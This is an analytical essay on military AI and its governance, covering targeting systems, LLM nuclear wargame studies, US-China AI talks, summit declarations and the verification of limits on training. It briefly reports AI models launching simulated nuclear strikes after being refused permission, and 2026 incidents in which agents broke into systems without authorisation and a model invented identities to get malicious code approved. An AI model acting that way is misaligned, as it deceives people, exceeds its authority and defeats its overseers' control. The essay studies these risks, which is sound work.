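
China has not fought a war since 1979, so the evidence about its military AI comes from doctrine and purchases. Its strategists expect war to become "intelligentized", with AI linking sensors, weapons and headquarters, and victory going to the side that understands the battle and decides faster.

"Harnessed Lightning", a 2021 CSET report, examined 343 AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that China's military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The main purposes included intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment will fail, information warfare, and navigation for unmanned vehicles. A 2025 CSET study covered more than 2,800 contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found that private companies and universities were winning work alongside the big state arms makers. Public contracts leave out the most secret projects, and they show what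 the military wants to buy but not whether it works.

Chinese officers and defence researchers also have doubts about military AI. "China's Military AI Roadblocks", a 2024 CSET report, reviewed dozens of their articles. The writers worried that the army had too little combat data to train AI on, that its networks and sensors were inadequate, and that an enemy could deceive its AI. Some feared that AI mistakes would escalate a crisis. The articles date from 2022 or earlier, before the latest models, but better models would not supply the missing combat data.

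South Korea turned to automated weapons early because of its border with North Korea. In 2010 it began testing the SGR-A1, a sentry gun from Samsung's arms business that detects people by heat and movement, can demand a password, and alerts an operator. Early descriptions included an automatic firing mode, but Samsung denied that the gun could fire without a person's command. The demilitarised zone is an unusually easy place to use such a weapon because hardly anyone is allowed to enter it, but the gun would still have to recognise a defector or a soldier trying to surrender.

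South Korea's need for automation is growing as its military shrinks. The country had about 450,000 troops in July 2025, a fifth fewer than six years earlier, and the number of 20-year-old men fell by 30% over the same period. North Korea has around 1.2 million troops. Machines can replace some border guards, but not reliably. In November 2020 a North Korean defector climbed the border fence without setting off its sensors, a failure the army blamed on loose screws.

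The United Kingdom is building a network similar to Maven. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" by 2027. A ship or satellite might spot a target, software would suggest which force could best attack it, and an officer could respond with an aircraft, a drone or a cyberattack. The plan assumes that faster decisions win battles, but British forces have not yet tested the complete network in war.

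### What an approval means when it takes seconds

Nearly all the governments that use these systems say that people remain in control. In practice, that control fails in several ways, and more time would fix only some of them.

As the officers described them, the checks on Lavender's targets were inadequate. Confirming that a target is a man removes women the system listed by mistake, but not men listed by mistake. If most of the errors were men, the error rate after approval was still close to 10%.

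The army could have checked more thoroughly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or less than six weeks for 20 officers working eight hours a day. Soldiers sometimes have only moments to strike a target, but they can check a name before the person appears. If the officers' account is right, the army spent only 20 seconds on each name mostly because it chose not to put in more effort.

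If the Israeli army's account is right, the 20 seconds are less alarming, because a short final approval is reasonable when analysts have already built the case from separate sources. One can therefore learn little from the length of the final step without knowing what came before it. The same applies to Maven. The opening attack on Iran hit a target every 86 seconds on average, but many officers worked at once and had chosen some of the targets long before. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing targets is still "exceedingly small".

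If press accounts are right, the failure at Minab was different because it came from outdated information. An officer working from an outdated file will reach the same wrong conclusion whether the review takes a minute or an hour. The remedy is newer information from another source, and someone with the authority to stop the strike when a warning comes in. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question the machine. They can do that only if the software shows them how old its information is and where it came from.

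A drone's pilot chooses the target but gives up the ability to call off the attack. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre. If the signal is gone and a child runs up to the target, the pilot can't stop the drone. Armies have long accepted this kind of risk, since an artillery crew can't recall a shell either. The risk becomes more serious as drones recognise targets from further away.

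People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most. Without such checks, an army cannot know whether AI has made its errors more or less common. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so companies don't supply them.

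### Whether military AI is decisive

The wars so far don't support the claim that a lead in today's AI systems gives a country a decisive military advantage. People who want the United States to stay ahead argue that a lead in AI could become one.

Iran is the clearest case. The United States and Israel had far better AI and far more firepower, and by July the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces, and few tankers risked the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. They could use AI to find more targets, but not to work out which strikes, if any, would make Iran give in.

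Israel had similar advantages over Hamas, but when the two sides agreed a ceasefire in October 2025, after two years of war, Hamas still had fighters and controlled part of Gaza. In Ukraine, both armies have drones with AI. A hit rate of 70–80% is a large tactical gain, but each army soon copies or counters the other's improvements, and guiding a drone by cable can achieve much of the same gain.

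Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's forecasts concern AI far more capable than Maven, so these examples don't refute them. An army that can do the work of 2,000 people with 20 has a real advantage, which might matter more in a short naval battle over Taiwan than in a long war against a country of 90 million people. But anyone who expects more powerful AI to be decisive has to explain why it would overcome the obstacles that mattered in Iran, which were political as much as technical.

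### Whether it makes accidental escalation more likely

AI could start or widen a war by accident if it misidentified an attack, or if it hurried leaders into responding before they understood what had happened. In September 1983, Soviet satellites mistakenly detected five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve many more, and reported the warning as a false alarm. An automatic system, or an officer with only 20 seconds to decide, might have passed the warning on as real.

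There is no well-documented case of AI accidentally starting a war between states, so researchers have put language models into simulated crises. These experiments test whether a model that advises leaders might push them toward force, and don't cover systems like Maven's computer vision.

The most alarming results come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and secretly chose its own action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level of escalation.

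| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened or began all-out nuclear war | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely deterred opponents, who backed down only a quarter of the time.

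By design, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out war, an accident had pushed it there from a lower level. But the accidents only ever raised the level of conflict, so the design itself made escalation more likely. The models were also playing to win a game, with no real lives at stake.

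Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could decline to escalate, or they could threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. The share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use them ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM.

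Repetition explains part of the difference between the two studies. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions a turn. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of independent decisions, about 47% of games of that length would include a nuclear attack. The rest of the gap probably comes from models responding to each other and from Payne's scenarios. A small risk in each answer can therefore add up to a large one if leaders consult a model throughout a long crisis.

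Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, which might reflect real differences in doctrine. The study has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show that models are more dangerous advisers than people.

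Changing a language model's settings and instructions can reduce escalation in wargames. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) adapted a 2024 wargame in which models had suddenly escalated. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days, and each action was scored from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for nuclear attack. Reducing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the average score by 48%. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

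Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results show that some of the escalation in earlier experiments came from careless use. But they tested only one model in one peaceful starting scenario, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more consistent but does not make them better. In the later study by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also chose nuclear use most often.

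A model that can act by itself may not follow instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models in 2025, and that some of the models launched nuclear strikes after being refused permission. No government is known to have given a language model the power to launch a nuclear strike, and most nuclear-armed states have said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is that a model influences the options an exhausted staff gives a leader.

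That danger probably grows with time pressure. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. But testing the model only without time pressure would not have revealed this increase, and armies are buying AI largely to make decisions faster.

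## What rival governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of this is legally binding, and neither government has published rules for carrying it out. Meetings of more countries, including some or all of the other four, have produced longer texts that are hardly more binding. Since 2025 the United States has also rejected several texts of a kind it used to support.

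### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came to discuss the risks of advanced models and China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for North America, complained about American restrictions. The meeting ended without a joint statement, and no second round followed before Joe Biden left office.

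Biden and Xi went further at their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where both governments said the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, the United Kingdom and France had already said this about their own arsenals in 2022, but China's agreement was new.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, not the warnings and advice that lead up to it, where AI is more likely to do harm. If software mistook satellites for missiles and a president ordered a strike in response, a human would still have made the decision. Neither government defined human control, and neither is known to have planned to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the statement probably did not change their plans. It did make such a plan harder to adopt later, because either government would have to break its word.

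### The American and Chinese texts of September 2026

After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, his administration and the Chinese government agreed to restart their talks on AI safety but announced few details, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents and kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). He wanted the two countries to agree on the main dangers, including AI agents that escape control and hackers who don't work for any government, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

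China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within US-China trade talks, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Trade talks are an unusual setting for discussing runaway AI, but a practical one, because the trade negotiators meet often and know each other, while the Geneva delegations met once. However, a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI too.

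Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House released its account of the results a few hours later, and Beijing released its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

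| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts match almost clause for clause, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". However, China's government continued to call it AI, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

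This would matter only if someone read the American term literally. If "SI incidents" covered only accidents involving AI far beyond human ability, there would be nothing to report through the channel.

### What counts as an incident

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is also unclear what each would have to tell the other. The texts set no deadline for a warning and do not name the officials who would send or receive one.

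Events in 2026 show why "incident" is hard to define. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without authorisation. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities during a British security test and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. OpenAI's agents were also behind the hack of Hugging Face. The United States would probably have had no duty to tell China about any of these if an incident means serious harm to the other country, but all of them might qualify if it means that a developer lost control of an agent that could act over the internet.

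Each government has reasons to prefer the narrower definition. Warning a rival reveals what a country's models can do and where its security is weak. A warning may also come late, since private companies usually find out first and may not want to tell their own government. Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for the Hugging Face attack. That may be fair, but it would not tell a Chinese official whether the agents were still running.

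The United States and the Soviet Union addressed a similar problem in 1971 by agreeing to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres in both capitals to exchange such messages. An AI accident is harder to recognise than a missing warhead, but Washington and Beijing could list some clear cases, such as an AI agent copying itself onto computers in the other country.

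A channel between Washington and Beijing would be most needed when relations are bad, but China has refused to talk at such times. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. In July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

At the September summit, the United States and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). If a drone or a warning system misidentified something in the Taiwan Strait, a military line would probably matter more than one run by trade negotiators.

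### What was written in Shenzhen and what Bessent reported

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington issued its rule on rented chips. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times.

There is little written record of agreement between rival governments. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump both countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control, but this was not a joint commitment. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, and that plan could include AI.

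Trump told NBC that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes the two leaders' approaches as contrasting.

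A day later, Bessent made the most important claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, but the evidence is his television interview, whereas both governments published the Lima commitment.

His wording also varied. The interview, as AsiaOne quotes it, contains three versions of the rule:

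- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Taken literally, the first version might forbid a drone from choosing its own target, as the Russian V2U reportedly does. The last would allow thousands of such drones if a general had ordered the offensive. Every version would allow the Lavender and Maven systems, because an officer approves the targets and no version sets a minimum time for that approval. As far as is known, an agreement this loose would not require either country to change anything in its armed forces.

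Putin joined Trump and Xi for a summit in Shenzhen, which produced a "Declaration toward Peace". Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) summarizes it as covering UN reform, fuel supplies, limits on international courts and the futility of nuclear war, and does not list AI. The three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no date, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

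Neither the United States nor China appears to have published any result from the AI dialogue due in November. There is no public definition of an incident, no shared test for models and no date for another session. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. Trade will probably dominate. They still have to settle the planned tariff cuts, and their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

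### The AI summits

The United Kingdom held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China, over some objections at home, but not Russia. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together, but the declaration did not oblige them to do more.

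The Bletchley summit still led to more changes than most later meetings. The British government used it to launch its testing institute, and the United States announced one of its own. Leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. A scientific report on AI risks, commissioned at the summit and led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, gave governments a common account of the evidence.

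China took part in the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, made more useful promises. They agreed to publish how they would measure severe risks and at what point they would stop developing or releasing a model. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published such policies shortly before the next summit. These promises are the closest any of the summits has come to limiting AI development, but each company sets its own limit and can change it.

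The Paris summit of February 2025 focused less on safety than earlier summits had. About 60 countries, including China and South Korea, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned other governments against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text said too little about national security. Because their objections differed, the refusals are not evidence of a common policy.

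In Delhi in February 2026, the United States again signed a summit declaration, along with China, the United Kingdom and more than 80 other countries and organisations. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The American signature is therefore poor evidence of what the government will do.

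### Declarations on military AI

The summits did not cover military AI, which governments have discussed at other meetings. In 2023 the United States published a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 states have endorsed, including the United Kingdom, South Korea and Israel but not China or Russia. The endorsing states say they will review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the most dangerous uses, test systems thoroughly and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways.

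These practices are sensible, and the declaration describes them in more detail than any summit text, but it is not binding and no one checks compliance. If the Israeli officers who described Lavender told the truth, the army approved targets with far less care than the declaration recommends. The army's account implies that it complied, and the declaration gives the other signatories no way to find out which account is true. An early version of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the Americans removed that passage before the final text.

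The Netherlands and South Korea started a broader series of conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 states, including the United States and China, signed a general call to action. Israel attended but did not sign, and the hosts did not invite Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more specific "Blueprint for Action", which called for human control over nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it but China did not, although Xi Jinping accepted much the same point about nuclear weapons in Lima two months later.

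The third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its list of 20 principles, including the United Kingdom and South Korea but not the United States or China. The principles were mild, affirming human responsibility for weapons that use AI and encouraging clear chains of command, testing and training. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries went ahead.

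In that game, a voluntary text can't solve the problem, because a government that expects its rival to ignore the principles has no reason to keep them unless it would follow them anyway. Most armies want weapons that work and respond to commands, which may be why the testing provisions attract so little opposition.

### Votes and talks on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. It asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea voted for it, Russia voted against, and China and Israel abstained.

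The United States had reversed its position by November 2025, when the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a new resolution encouraging states to finish preparing the elements of an agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five opponents, and China abstained again. Such resolutions are not binding, but they show that most governments want rules, and that the countries with the most experience of using AI in combat mostly do not want them.

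| State | Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 | US-led military declaration | REAIM texts, 2023 and 2026 | UN votes on autonomous weapons, 2023 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Refused | Wrote it | Signed, then did not | For, then against |
| China | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Signed, then did not | Abstained twice |
| Russia | Not invited | Not signed | Not signed | Signed neither | Against twice |
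| Israel | Signed | Not signed | Signed | Signed neither | Abstained, then against |
| South Korea | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed both | For twice |
| United Kingdom | Hosted and signed | Refused | Signed | Signed both | For twice |

On autonomous weapons, the United States now votes with Russia and against its allies the United Kingdom and South Korea, so the table doesn't divide neatly into an American camp and a Chinese one. The United Kingdom and South Korea have the most consistent record of the six, perhaps because they would do most of what the texts call for anyway.

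A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2019 it agreed on 11 principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. Its last mandate, from 2023, was to draft elements of an agreement by consensus and report to a review conference in November 2026.

The group made some progress on definitions. Its working text described an autonomous weapon roughly as one that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without a person intervening in those tasks. That is much broader than Russia's definition and also broader than China's. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it applied the term only to weapons that nobody could stop once activated, that killed indiscriminately and that could learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army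 would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up anything.

In September 2025, 42 states said the working text from the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons was a good enough basis for negotiations. But the group's mandate did not require it to negotiate a treaty, and left open whether the eventual agreement would be binding. Even if the group had fully succeeded, governments would still have had to decide whether they wanted a treaty, and Russia and the United States could have blocked one. After 12 years of discussion, including three of informal meetings, the talks have clarified what governments disagree about but have not stopped anyone from building or using an autonomous weapon.

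### The UN panel and dialogue

The General Assembly had more success with civilian AI in 2024. In March it adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. The United States and China supported each other's resolutions, and both passed without a vote.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI without recommending policies, and the Dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. Both deal only with non-military uses. This kept out the most contentious subject, but the panel therefore cannot examine Maven, Lavender or the drones in Ukraine.

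The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. Washington called the panel an overreach. The panel could still be useful without American support, since scientists in rival countries can read its reports. But its findings are not binding, and a government that objected to the panel's existence is unlikely to change policy because of them.

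### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

Supporters of the US–China talks claim modest benefits for them. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told an audience in July that talking is how Washington learns where China is going with AI and what its failures are. By that standard, the talks can succeed without producing an agreement. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group thinks starting with an easy subject, such as farm trade, can build trust for harder ones like AI and chips. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the friendship between two leaders.

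Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later. This is some evidence that one agreement can help bring about another. But both followed the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened the two governments into wanting agreements, so the hotline may have contributed little to the treaty.

In the stag hunt described earlier, a state restrains itself once it is confident enough that its rival will too. Small steps such as talks raise that confidence only if a rival that meant to cheat would be less likely to take them, but any government can agree to a hotline or praise human control. An honest warning about an embarrassing accident would be better evidence, because it would hurt the sender's reputation. A demonstration of how each country tests its models would also be better evidence.

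The case against small steps is that governments use them to avoid real limits. The Shenzhen declaration's wording about nuclear war dates from 1985. Croucher notes that the leaders of five nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at using nuclear weapons. The wording has outlasted New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, which expired in February 2026.

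*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, complains that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The two policies are compatible in principle, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on missiles while trading very little advanced technology. But Beijing may doubt that a country trying to hold China back wants it to be safe.

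The critics are right only if governments had a stronger option that the talks displaced. That seems unlikely between the United States and China. Trump rejected strict rules on AI the same day he endorsed guardrails, so the alternative to the incident channel was probably nothing. The critics have a better case on autonomous weapons. Opponents of a treaty say the subject belongs in Geneva, where each of them has a veto, and this argument has helped keep negotiations from starting elsewhere.

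Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the Geneva talks, as others did to ban landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United Kingdom joined both treaties, but the United States, China, Russia, Israel and South Korea joined neither and would probably stay out of this one too. The earlier treaties still reduced the use of both weapons for years, partly by making them disreputable. However, several European countries left the landmine treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

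Later multilateral agreements have mostly been weaker than earlier ones, which suggests that small steps are not building trust. The texts went from a warning about catastrophe at Bletchley to voluntary initiatives in Delhi, and REAIM signatures fell from about 60 to 35. The US–China record in 2026 is a little better, with the two governments agreeing to talk in May and to a channel in September. The next step would be to define an incident and run a drill, which would require neither country to slow down its AI companies or give up a weapon.

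## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

Governments could probably check a limit on the largest training runs if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres, though a country with enough hidden chips could evade the inspections. They could not yet check the limit with instruments alone, because most of these are prototypes. A promise to keep people in control of weapons would be much harder to check, as would the incident warnings that Washington and Beijing have agreed on, though a government deceived about the warnings would lose much less.

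### What each agreement would have to check

| Agreement | What a government needs to know about its rival | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of AI incidents | Whether it has kept an incident quiet | High, but deception costs little |
| Shared testing methods | Whether it ran the tests on the model it really uses | Low for open-weight models, moderate for others |
| Limits on training | How many chips it has, where they are and what they compute | High, but chips leave physical traces |
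| Human control of weapons | What software its weapons run and how officers approve attacks | Very high |

Nobody can prove that a rival has had no accidents. But incidents that do harm abroad tend to become public anyway, as the hack of Hugging Face did, and everyone would then notice that no warning had come. A government that received no warning would be no worse off than before the warning channel existed.

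Shared tests are easy to check when the model is open, since American officials can download a Chinese model and test it themselves. Closed models are harder to check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used a security feature of computer chips to run safety tests. The feature lets one party run its test on another party's model without either seeing the other's material. The tester still has to establish that the model tested is the one the company uses.

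Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verifying limits on training into four questions: whether each declared run happened as its owner claims, whether it obeyed the rules, whether known data centres also do undeclared work, and whether hidden data centres exist. A cheater will exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so very good answers to three are worth little if inspectors can only guess at the fourth.

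### Finding the chips

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for detection at about 10,000 H100s, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. That many chips need cooling towers or very large chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit into a 12-metre container. One image classifier cited in the paper found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

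Electricity records help in a similar way, because a data centre, unlike an office, uses nearly the same amount of power day and night. But so do cryptocurrency mines and some factories. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that a violator could build inside a power station, or build underground and pump the heat into a lake. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when a government is actively hiding a site, nobody can rule out the existence of a data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips.

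A chip registry tracks chips from the factory onward, so inspectors don't have to search for them. The manufacturer gives each chip a serial number, owners report every sale and move, and inspectors visit a random sample to check that the chips are at their registered locations. This is feasible because few companies make advanced chips and the memory they use.

Chips could also help confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over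 several years.

The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest but leave about a million unaccounted for. An honest declaration by China of its chips would reveal the smuggled Nvidia ones, so Beijing would be very unlikely to make one unless Washington first promised not to use it against the owners.

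### A worked training run

A treaty might forbid training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the level at which South Korea's AI law adds safety duties. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, some 40% of its maximum. A run at the limit would therefore take 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14), or 2.5 × 10^11, chip-seconds. Dividing that by the number of chips gives the run's length in seconds.

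The last column assumes that better algorithms keep cutting the number of operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, the rate the halt treaty's drafters estimate. After three years, a model as capable as today's would need one twenty-seventh as many operations.

| H100s | Visibility from a satellite | Time needed now | Time needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Clear | 29 days | 26 hours |
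| 10,000 | Near the limit | 9½ months | 11 days |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary building | 8 years | 3½ months |
| 100 | Fits in a container | 79 years | 3 years |

A cheat with 1,000 chips therefore poses no threat today but will pose a serious one in three years. The treaty could lower its limit each year, but inspectors would then have to find ever smaller sites. Faster chips make this problem worse. Spreading training over several places does too, because ten hidden sites of 1,000 chips each are much harder to find than one site of 10,000. Companies have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, according to Ansari, though models of that size are small.

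Baker and colleagues accept that no treaty could hold back a capability indefinitely. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments can understand each new danger and prepare defences before it spreads. That aim is reasonable for hacking or biological weapons, but it does less to address the fear that the first superintelligence would be uncontrollable, which would require a limit on AI capabilities that holds until somebody solves alignment.

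### Checking what a chip computed

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training without reading a company's code or data:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory. It stores a hash of the copy, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
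3. Inspectors pick chips at random, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer shows which run each hash came from, and the two sides repeat part of that run on computers they both trust. If the results match, the record is genuine and inspectors can see whether the run obeyed the rules.

A developer who had used the chip for a secret run would have no innocent record that produced the right hash.

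The inspectors need to find only one chip from the forbidden run. If the world has *C* chips and a run at the limit takes *D* chip-days, Shavit's formula requires about 885 × *C*/*D* checks a year for a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, so a run at a limit of 10^26 operations takes about 1.16 million H100-days. With the equivalent of 17 million H100s in the world, inspectors would have to check about 13,000 chips a year. Shavit thinks one inspector could check 1,000 a year, so 13 inspectors would be enough. After three years of better algorithms, the work would take about 350 inspectors, not counting growth in the number of chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

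The chips themselves are a bigger obstacle than a shortage of inspectors. The method works only on chips that inspectors know about and that have the logging software, which no chip yet has. Many existing chips also aren't secure enough to stop an owner from disabling the software. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing even 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Thirty days is also too long when a run on 100,000 chips takes 29, though Shavit suggests looking for runs well below the limit to catch them before they reach it.

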